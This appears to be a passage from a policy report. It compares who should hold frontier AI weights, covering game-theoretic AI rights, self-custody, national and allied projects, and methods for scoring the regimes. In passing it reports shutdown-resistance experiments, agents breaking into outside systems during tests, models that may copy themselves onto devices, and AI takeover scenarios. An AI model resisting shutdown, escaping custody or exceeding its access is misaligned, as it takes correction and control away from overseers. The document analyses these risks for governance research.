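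This peace is fragile. To make obedience worthwhile for the AI, people have to give it more than 1,000 of what they would have gained from a successful attack. They must also have more than 3,000 left, so the peace is possible only if a successful attack is worth more than 4,000. Salib and Goldstein show that the solution fails at 3,999, although the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Oddly, people are also safe only while they exploit the AI. If they became kinder and left it alone, it would do better to attack.

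The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise. Every improvement in its treatment requires people to give something up, so they would be tempted to repeal the law once they felt strong enough. Anthropic's commitment is easier to believe because it costs the company very little, but for the same reason it is poor evidence of what a company would do if keeping a model became expensive or dangerous.

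### How contracts could change the game

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. For example, an AI might agree to invent a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. Without an enforceable contract, each side does better by taking what the other offers and giving nothing back, but if a court makes the cheating side pay damages, both do better by keeping the deal.

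The two sides could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. Smaller deals avoid this problem, and each one makes peace slightly more valuable. Suppose trade is worth an extra 250 a year to each side and both value each year at 90 percent of the one before. All future trade is then worth 250 ÷ 0.1 = 2,500. That raises the value of peace from 3,000 to 5,500, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack.

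Mutual attack is still possible, because a side that expects an attack does better to fight. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Let *V* be the value of peace and *q* the probability that the other side will be peaceful. Leaving the other side alone is worth *qV*, and attacking is worth 5,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*). Peace is therefore the better choice when

*q* > 1,000 ÷ (*V* − 4,000).

Each side has to be at least 67 percent confident that the other will be peaceful when *V* is 5,500, but only 25 percent confident when *V* is 8,000. Peace thus requires less trust when there is more trade, but it still requires some.

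### Three objections

The first objection is that property would make a misaligned system more dangerous. It could save its earnings, buy chips and wait until it was strong enough to win. Salib and Goldstein answer that the same wealth would give it something to lose, so fines and other penalties would begin to deter it. They would also withhold rights to improve itself, to copy itself without oversight and to keep its abilities private. Those limits are sensible, but somebody has to enforce them against a system that may be good at hiding what it does. Salib and Goldstein concede that the rights they propose will do little good if people eventually have nothing to offer that an AI needs.

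Others doubt that people would keep their side of the bargain, because legislators could heavily tax or seize an AI's earnings. Salib and Goldstein reply that this would end trade that benefits people too, and that governments rarely tax foreign companies into worthlessness even though those companies cannot vote. That argument is more convincing for a country as a whole than for each person or group in it. The game treats people as a single player, but one government or company could profit from seizing an AI's assets while everyone else lost the benefits of peace. A rival state might also delete a system that had full rights in its home country.

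The main problem is that nobody knows what an AI system wants, or whether it wants anything. Salib and Goldstein say that behaviour is enough, because people can observe it without settling whether a system is conscious. Yet in the shutdown experiments, a few words of instruction changed behaviour from almost constant resistance to none. If a system's apparent preferences depend that much on wording, it is unclear which of them a contract should serve. It is also unclear who the other party would be when thousands of copies run at once. Salib and Goldstein leave this open, though they think copies with identical goals might act as one.

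### Could a model hold its own weights?

Self-custody by escape leaves people with the least control, because an outsider who found one copy would not know how many others existed. The largest models would still need a lot of hardware owned by someone else, but small ones would not. Based on its own experiments, Anthropic has suggested that small models may be only months from being able to copy themselves onto household devices such as smart ovens.

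People could also grant self-custody by law. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI should own its weights and the computing power it needs, and that nobody should be able to take these away. It argues that people's ability to turn a superintelligent AI off is the main reason such a system would try to seize power. It adds that if several such systems existed, secure survival would discourage any one of them from trying to dominate.

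Removing the off-switch takes away one motive for attack, but the systems in Salib and Goldstein's game also fight over resources. An AI that could not be deleted could still try to get more chips. The proposal would give it more protection than people have, since a court can seize a person's property or lock up someone dangerous. The proposal also goes further than Salib and Goldstein's, because an AI that owned both its weights and its computers could more easily copy and improve itself undetected.

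If a model were granted custody of itself, its survival would be more secure and it would have a much better fallback if a negotiation failed. Its accountability would depend on the terms. With money and a legal identity, it could pay damages, which no current model can do. But if its weights and computers were off limits, a court would have little power to make it pay. Outsiders could intervene only if the law made an exception for emergencies.

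Alexander and Simon think that AI rights are compatible with an off-switch. They were responding to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others, who fear that such rights would outlaw it. Under American law, a government can already quarantine people or detain them before trial to protect others. By the same reasoning, it could require every AI with rights to have a reversible off-switch, subject to regular safety reviews. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify. The question arises only for an AI that the law recognises as a natural person, because a state can dissolve a corporation. Alexander and Simon do not think current language models qualify, and they neither support nor oppose building systems that would.

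A reversible switch solves the legal problem better than the practical one. It works only if the system has no copies elsewhere and people can use the switch without waiting for a hearing in an emergency. For a system with goals, a suspension that never ended would be much the same as deletion. But suspension lets people correct a mistaken decision, as long as somebody keeps the stored copy safe.

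An independent archive could also protect a model's persistence without giving the model custody of itself. The archive would keep the weights, while people controlled the chips and decided when the model ran. People would lose very little, because once every running copy is off, deleting the weights adds only protection against theft or unauthorised reuse. An archive might satisfy a system that minded only deletion, but it would not satisfy one that minded being idle or having its goals changed. The experiments so far cannot distinguish between these cases.

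## Published comparisons, and how to build a fairer one

Most published comparisons of control regimes cover only a few options, typically private companies, a national project and an international one. They usually concern who should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), not who should hold the weights, but whoever ran the project would normally hold them too. The writers disagree about which option is best, and several admit serious doubts about their own answer.

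### One Western project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2024) compares a single Western AGI project with several competing ones on three criteria: racing, the concentration of power and the security of the model weights.

A merger would end the race between Western companies. Hadshar and Davidson think the gain might be small, because regulation could also slow that race and companies sometimes compete to look safer than their rivals. They cannot tell how a merger would affect the race with China. Pooling all Western chips could lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the chip supply. A government that had merged its companies to beat China would also find it politically hard to stop. The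 effect on security is also unclear. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with, but it would attract more serious attacks, and probably sooner.

They are clearer that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no competitor with the expertise and motive to expose it, less reason to sell good models to everyone else, and closer ties to the president. They therefore guess that a merger would do more harm than good, though they call the overall question very unclear. They say they could be wrong if only a central project can keep its weights safe, or if regulation fails to restrain the companies. They put the risk of disaster from misaligned AI below 10 percent, but accept that it might still outweigh the danger of concentrated power.

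Their guess depends heavily on their view that regulation could feasibly control the worst effects of racing. The record since then is discouraging, as Congress has passed no law on frontier models and agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a merged project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power, but the same question applies to a private company that gets far enough ahead of its regulator. However, Judge Lin's finding that the Department of War retaliated against Anthropic supports their worry about close ties between a developer and the government.

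Hadshar and Davidson conclude that choosing between one project and several matters less than getting a good version of either. A good single project might do only the main training run and the safety tests, then share models slightly behind the frontier with companies that would adapt them and sell access. Several projects might work well if each needed a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

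### Private, national or allied

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield describes four institutions that form one plan. Governments would regulate large training runs, an international agency would check the national regulators, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. The fourth institution is a US-led allied project, which Belfield compares with a private and a national one. The table shows how Belfield ranks the three on seven properties.

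| Property | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Allied | National | Private |
| Security against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Safety testing before use | Allied | National | Private |
| Avoiding a race | Allied | Private | National |
| Avoiding conflict | Allied | Private | National |
| Resistance to misuse by its owner | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

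Belfield does not add up the places, and a ranking based on their totals can change without any new evidence if criteria are split or merged. With 1 point for the best place, 2 for the second and 3 for the worst, the allied project has the lowest and therefore best total, 10, and the other two tie at 16. But avoiding a race and avoiding conflict have identical rows and overlap a good deal, since a race can lead to conflict. If they count as one property, the national project moves ahead of the private one, with 13 points to 14.

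Ranks also don't show how far apart the options are. The allied project ranks last on feasibility, which could mean that it is a little harder to set up than the others or that it will never happen, in which case its five first places don't matter.

Belfield offers the ranking to contribute to a debate, not to resolve it. The allied project's high rankings depend on how much influence the allies would have. Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions and the other members to be free to object or leave. Leaving is a serious threat before a model exists, because allied countries control much of the chip supply chain, but a weaker one afterwards, because the cluster and the weights would be in the United States.

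The allied project's first-place ranking for avoiding conflict is also open to question. Belfield argues that rivals would fear a surprise attack less, since the United States would struggle to plan one secretly with so many partners. But Belfield also expects the alliance to have a clear lead over everyone else, so Fearon's commitment problem would remain however many countries shared that lead.

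### An international project and its alternatives

William MacAskill weighs an international project against three alternatives in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026):

- **A US-only project.** An international one would limit the power of any single country and might have a longer lead, because it could pool resources. It would also be more bureaucratic, and more people could leak the weights.
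- **Regulated companies.** An international project could reduce racing and improve security, but it would concentrate power and perhaps slow innovation.
- **A project led by the United Nations.** A coalition of democracies would be easier to set up and could avoid deadlock in the Security Council. It would have less legitimacy and would be less likely to include China.

MacAskill tentatively prefers the international project, and puts political feasibility first among his criteria. In a footnote to the version in Forethought's newsletter, he says he has become more hesitant since he first wrote the note. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up AI research only moderately, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to solve alignment, the problem of making models pursue the goals people intend. In either case, a monopoly on development would be less useful.

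The voting rules may give the other members less protection than he intends. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries that keep the rules, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale. The United States could pass ordinary decisions alone, but major ones, such as publishing the weights, would need two thirds of the votes. According to the plan's summary, two thirds of the founders must also agree, so any four of the other eight could block a major decision.

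The draft treaty leaves out that condition. It also lets companies buy non-voting shares. If companies held the whole 23 percent as non-voting shares and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and could make every major decision alone.

As further safeguards, the plan would give each founding country part of the encrypted weights and let its leaders use kill switches in the data centres. MacAskill concedes that the United States might refuse the switches. In a milder version, each country would own some of the chips and could destroy only those. The United States could then keep using its own chips if it had obtained a complete copy of the weights.

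Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains that the voting rules get so much attention because the first AGI project could become a world government in practice if AI research accelerated sharply enough. Its conclusions are tentative and are not meant as a judgement of all the relevant factors. One of its arguments for a coalition of democracies over a global body relies on counting people in powers of ten. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented citizens is an increase of eight powers of ten, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one. In absolute numbers, the second step is much larger, because it adds more than 7 billion people.

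### Markets, public ownership and the commons

Adam Thierer's essay for R Street Institute gives four reasons to reject state control: officials would pick winners and slow innovation, companies would compete for political favours, the United States would lose its advantage over rivals, and the government would gain influence over what people can read and write with AI. His evidence is mostly historical. The economist Alfred Kahn, for example, found the US airline regulator so protective of existing airlines that he helped to abolish it. More recently, the Trump administration used its special share in US Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open. Thierer also quotes OECD reports that found political interference and a lack of accountability in state-owned companies.

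Thierer expresses no uncertainty and does not weigh the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI. The market he defends, where thousands of entrepreneurs try out new ideas, is also unlike frontier AI, where a few companies depend on a few chip suppliers. In one of his better examples, the head of the US broadcasting regulator threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage. This weakens his case against government ownership in particular, because the government did not own the broadcasters.

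*National Security Case for AI* (2024) defends nearly the opposite position. It argues that relying on unregulated national champions endangers national security, and proposes publicly owned cloud infrastructure, data and model development, along with utility-style regulation of private AI companies. Kahn's experience is a warning about the regulation, as the OECD's findings are about the public ownership. Cato Institute's *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* rejects even federal shares in AI companies. President Trump is exploring ways to give the public such a stake, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of the largest companies and sit on their boards. Shares would not necessarily give the government custody, but board seats could give it a say in who has it.

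In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes leaving AGI development to companies but letting people and governments worldwide buy shares. The host government could still block unsafe products but would promise not to seize the company. Bostrom calls the model very imperfect but finds it relatively attractive. One of his arguments uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1. If Americans owned equal shares of a national project and nobody else owned any, 4.2 percent of the world's people would own everything, and the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, which is slightly less unequal.

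That comparison measures who profits better than it measures who decides. Bostrom's example includes founder shares with 1,000 votes each. If these made up 1 percent of all shares and every other share had one vote, their holders would have 91 percent of the votes. The government's promise not to seize the company is also hard to believe, because the government would be most tempted to break it when the company was most powerful. Bostrom suggests making seizure costly, for instance by placing data centres in several countries.

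*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* argues for an alternative to control by companies or the state. It builds on the work of the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that had managed fisheries, forests and irrigation systems together, some for centuries. These communities tended to have clear membership, rules that members could change, monitors who answered to the members, and penalties that rose with the seriousness of the offence. Ostrom distinguished such a commons from open access, where anyone can take what they like. Published weights are closer to open access, though a community could still govern shared computing power or decide together how to maintain a model.

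The paper uses Ostrom's principles to classify institutions, but does not show that a commons would control a frontier model better than a company or state. It lists free-riding, scarce computing power and "openwashing" (exaggerated claims of openness) among the obstacles. Gradual penalties would be a particular problem because a member who leaks a secret model does all the damage at once, whereas a fisher who takes too many fish can pay a fine and do better next season.

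Adopting only half of a combined reform may be worse than adopting none of it. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that opening the weights without providing public computing power leaves audits to whoever owns the chips, and that providing the computing power alone turns the people who allocate access into gatekeepers. A comparison that scores each part separately and adds up the results will miss this.

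### Why the comparisons disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from different baselines. Hadshar and Davidson compare a single project with companies under effective regulation, while Bostrom often compares his shareholder model with a new Manhattan Project. A centralised project looks worse next to well-regulated companies than next to an unrestrained race. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* includes a worldwide halt among its options and calls a US national project extremely dangerous.

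The baseline can determine whether a proposal looks cautious. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a global AI project as one possible condition for relaxing an international agreement that restricts development. The project would then allow more AI development than the agreement had, but if governments set it up today and banned all others, it would allow less than now. The paper also warns that a successful global project could become powerful relative to a single member state.

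Writers also tend to compare the ideal version of one regime with the real version of another. Thierer does this when he compares a lively market with flawed state-owned companies. Plans for a government project may instead compare an ideal project with today's companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks, along with plans for dealing with stolen weights and internal power grabs. A project that did all this might well be safer than today's companies, but companies could adopt many of the same measures.

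A fair comparison would consider all the regimes in their ideal form, or all of them as they would work in practice. In practice, officials might set up a national project secretly and in a hurry. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and that Vice President Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt's death.

People can also agree on what a regime would do and still disagree about whether to adopt it. Suppose that merging all Western projects would cut the risk of a takeover by AI by a quarter but raise the risk of a takeover by people from 2 to 7 percent. Someone who puts the initial risk from AI at 40 percent would expect the merger to cut that risk by 10 percentage points and add 5 to the other, which is worthwhile if both disasters are equally bad. On the same assumption, someone who puts the initial risk at 4 percent would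 oppose the merger, because it would cut the risk from AI by only 1 point. A person who thinks human extinction is much worse than a permanent dictatorship could support the merger even with the lower estimate. More research on the effects of mergers would not settle this disagreement, which is about the initial risk and values.

### The evidence for each regime

A fairer comparison would start by showing how strong the evidence is for each regime. In the table below, "strong" means direct observation or the text of a law, "moderate" means one or a few real cases, contracts or market estimates, and "weak" means theory, analogy, argument or an experiment in an artificial setting. Each grade applies only to the finding in its cell. A blank cell means there is no evidence worth grading. "Survival" means that people survive, which includes avoiding war.

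| Regime | Survival | Accountability | Who has leverage over whom | Outsiders' ability to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer custody | METR found that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. *Incident record, moderate* | California's SB 53 holds a developer to its own policy but lets it rewrite the policy. *Statute, strong* | Host over developer and developer over customers, as AWS's arrangements suggest. *Contracts, moderate* | A host such as AWS can stop copies on its own machines. *Contracts, moderate* |
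| Supervised custody | | Judge Lin reviewed Hegseth's ban; officials withdrew the June order before a court tested it. *Two cases, moderate* | State over developer, but Lin's order shows that the military also depended on Anthropic for new models. *Two cases, moderate* | Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, according to Axios. *One case, moderate* |
| State custody | Fearon's theory gives rivals a reason to strike early. *Theory, weak* | Few people in Congress knew of the Manhattan Project, Bostrom notes. *Precedent, moderate* | Government over companies; chip-making allies over government, MacAskill argues. *Argument, weak* | MIRI notes that Stuxnet hit only about 11 percent of its possible targets. *Precedent, weak* |
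| Joint custody | Allies would make a surprise attack harder to plan, Belfield argues. *Argument, weak* | *Intelsat 12* describes a board of member states; outsiders had no vote. *Precedent, moderate* | Largest member over the others, as in Intelsat's early years. *Precedent, moderate* | |
| Open weights | Commey's results depend on assumed harms. *Formal model, weak* | Anyone can audit the model, but Lovén notes that this takes computing power. *Argument, weak* | Customers over closed developers, given the short lag that Epoch AI and Mozilla estimate. *Market estimates, moderate* | Nobody can recall every copy, as Özcan and colleagues stress. *Observation, strong* |
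| Self-custody | *Against Coercion* expects less conflict; Salib and Goldstein's game suggests that a fight over resources could remain. *Theory, weak* | | Model over people, by Fearon's logic, because it could survive without a deal. *Theory, weak* | Anthropic's experiments suggest that small models may soon copy themselves. *Experiment, weak* |

Each blank has a different reason. No case shows that a state order to a developer prevented a catastrophe. No group of states has ever shared a kill switch for a frontier model, so nobody knows whether one would work in a crisis. No model has ever had to answer to a court or any other forum for what it did with its own weights. A scorer who has to fill in a blank should give a wide range rather than a zero.

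Anyone scoring the leverage column would first have to decide whose bargaining power should grow. The intervention column raises a similar problem, because the answer depends on who is trying to stop the project.

### A worked example

The scores in this example are invented. They run from 0 to 10, where higher is better, and leave out bargaining power. "Intervention" means the ability of the regime's own government to stop the project. A foreign government would probably give state custody a much lower score for intervention.

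| | Survival | Accountability | Intervention | Equal weights | Accountability counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State custody | 7 | 3 | 8 | 6.0 | 5.25 |
| Supervised custody | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.7 | 5.75 |

Two people who accept every score in the table can recommend different regimes if they weight the criteria differently. With equal weights, state custody scores (7 + 3 + 8) ÷ 3, or 6.0, and supervised custody scores (5 + 6 + 6) ÷ 3, or about 5.7. If accountability counts double, state custody scores (7 + 2 × 3 + 8) ÷ 4, or 5.25, and supervised custody comes out ahead with (5 + 2 × 6 + 6) ÷ 4, or 5.75.

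Before choosing weights, it makes sense to check whether one regime dominates another, meaning that it is at least as good on every outcome and better on at least one. A dominant regime scores higher overall whatever the weights, as long as each outcome counts for something. Neither regime in the example dominates the other, but a better version of state custody could dominate the original. This would happen if an independent court and a strong legislative committee raised its accountability score from 3 to 5 without lowering the other scores. The improved version would average 6.7 with equal weights and 6.25 with accountability doubled, beating supervised custody in both cases. This is Hadshar and Davidson's point about good and bad versions, though supervised custody could be improved in the same way.

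A sensitivity test shows how much the inputs can change before the result does. In the example, the top-ranked regime switches from state custody to supervised custody when accountability's share of the total weight rises above 40 percent. This threshold is useful because people who cannot agree on an exact weight may still agree on whether it should be above or below 40 percent.

The scores need the same test. If state custody got 7 for intervention instead of 8, the two regimes would tie at equal weights. Suppose each of the six scores is equally likely to be correct, a point too high or a point too low. State custody would then win in 60 percent of the combinations, tie in 17 percent and lose in 23 percent. A lead of 0.3 points means very little when the scores come from weak evidence. The test also assumes that the errors are independent, which they are not if one optimistic belief about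 governments raised several scores at once.

A minimum threshold excludes any regime that does too badly on a particular outcome. Requiring at least 4 for accountability rules out state custody, and requiring at least 6 for survival rules out supervised custody, however well they do on other outcomes. If both rules apply, neither regime qualifies, and someone has to improve one of them, consider a different regime or openly lower a threshold. Thresholds prevent a high score on one outcome from hiding a failure on another, but setting them still requires judgement.

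### When a loss is permanent

An average lets gains on one outcome make up for losses on another. This is reasonable when people can correct the losses later. A slow regulator can hire more staff, and a company that publishes too little can publish more next year. But people cannot remove an AI system that has permanently taken control or reverse human extinction, and they may be unable to remove a dictator whose police and army are machines.

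Suppose that a permanent catastrophe would reduce a regime's score to 0 in every later year. Until then, one regime scores 9 a year and has a 2 percent yearly risk of catastrophe, while another scores 7 and has a 0.5 percent risk. In the first year, the riskier regime has the higher expected score, 8.8 against 7.0. After 50 years, it has only a 36 percent chance of having avoided catastrophe, compared with 78 percent for the safer one, and its expected score in that year is 3.3 against 5.4. Comparing the regimes over one year would therefore favor the wrong one for anyone who cares about the next 50.

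Some scorers multiply scores instead of adding them, so that a very low score on one outcome lowers the overall score more. In the worked example, supervised custody then scores higher even with equal weights, because the cube root of 5 × 6 × 6 is 5.6 and the cube root of 7 × 3 × 8 is 5.5. Multiplying is no more objective than taking the ordinary average, because choosing to multiply is a judgement about how much good results on other outcomes can make up for a bad one.

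A threshold on the probability of permanent loss is easier to explain to the public. It should cover takeover by people as well as by AI, or it will favour whichever regime has its main danger counted only in the ordinary scores. The probabilities are very uncertain, so a cautious scorer would check whether each regime meets the threshold at the high end of the estimated range. The scorer should also count how many later decisions a regime leaves open. Keeping a model private, for example, preserves the option of publishing it later.
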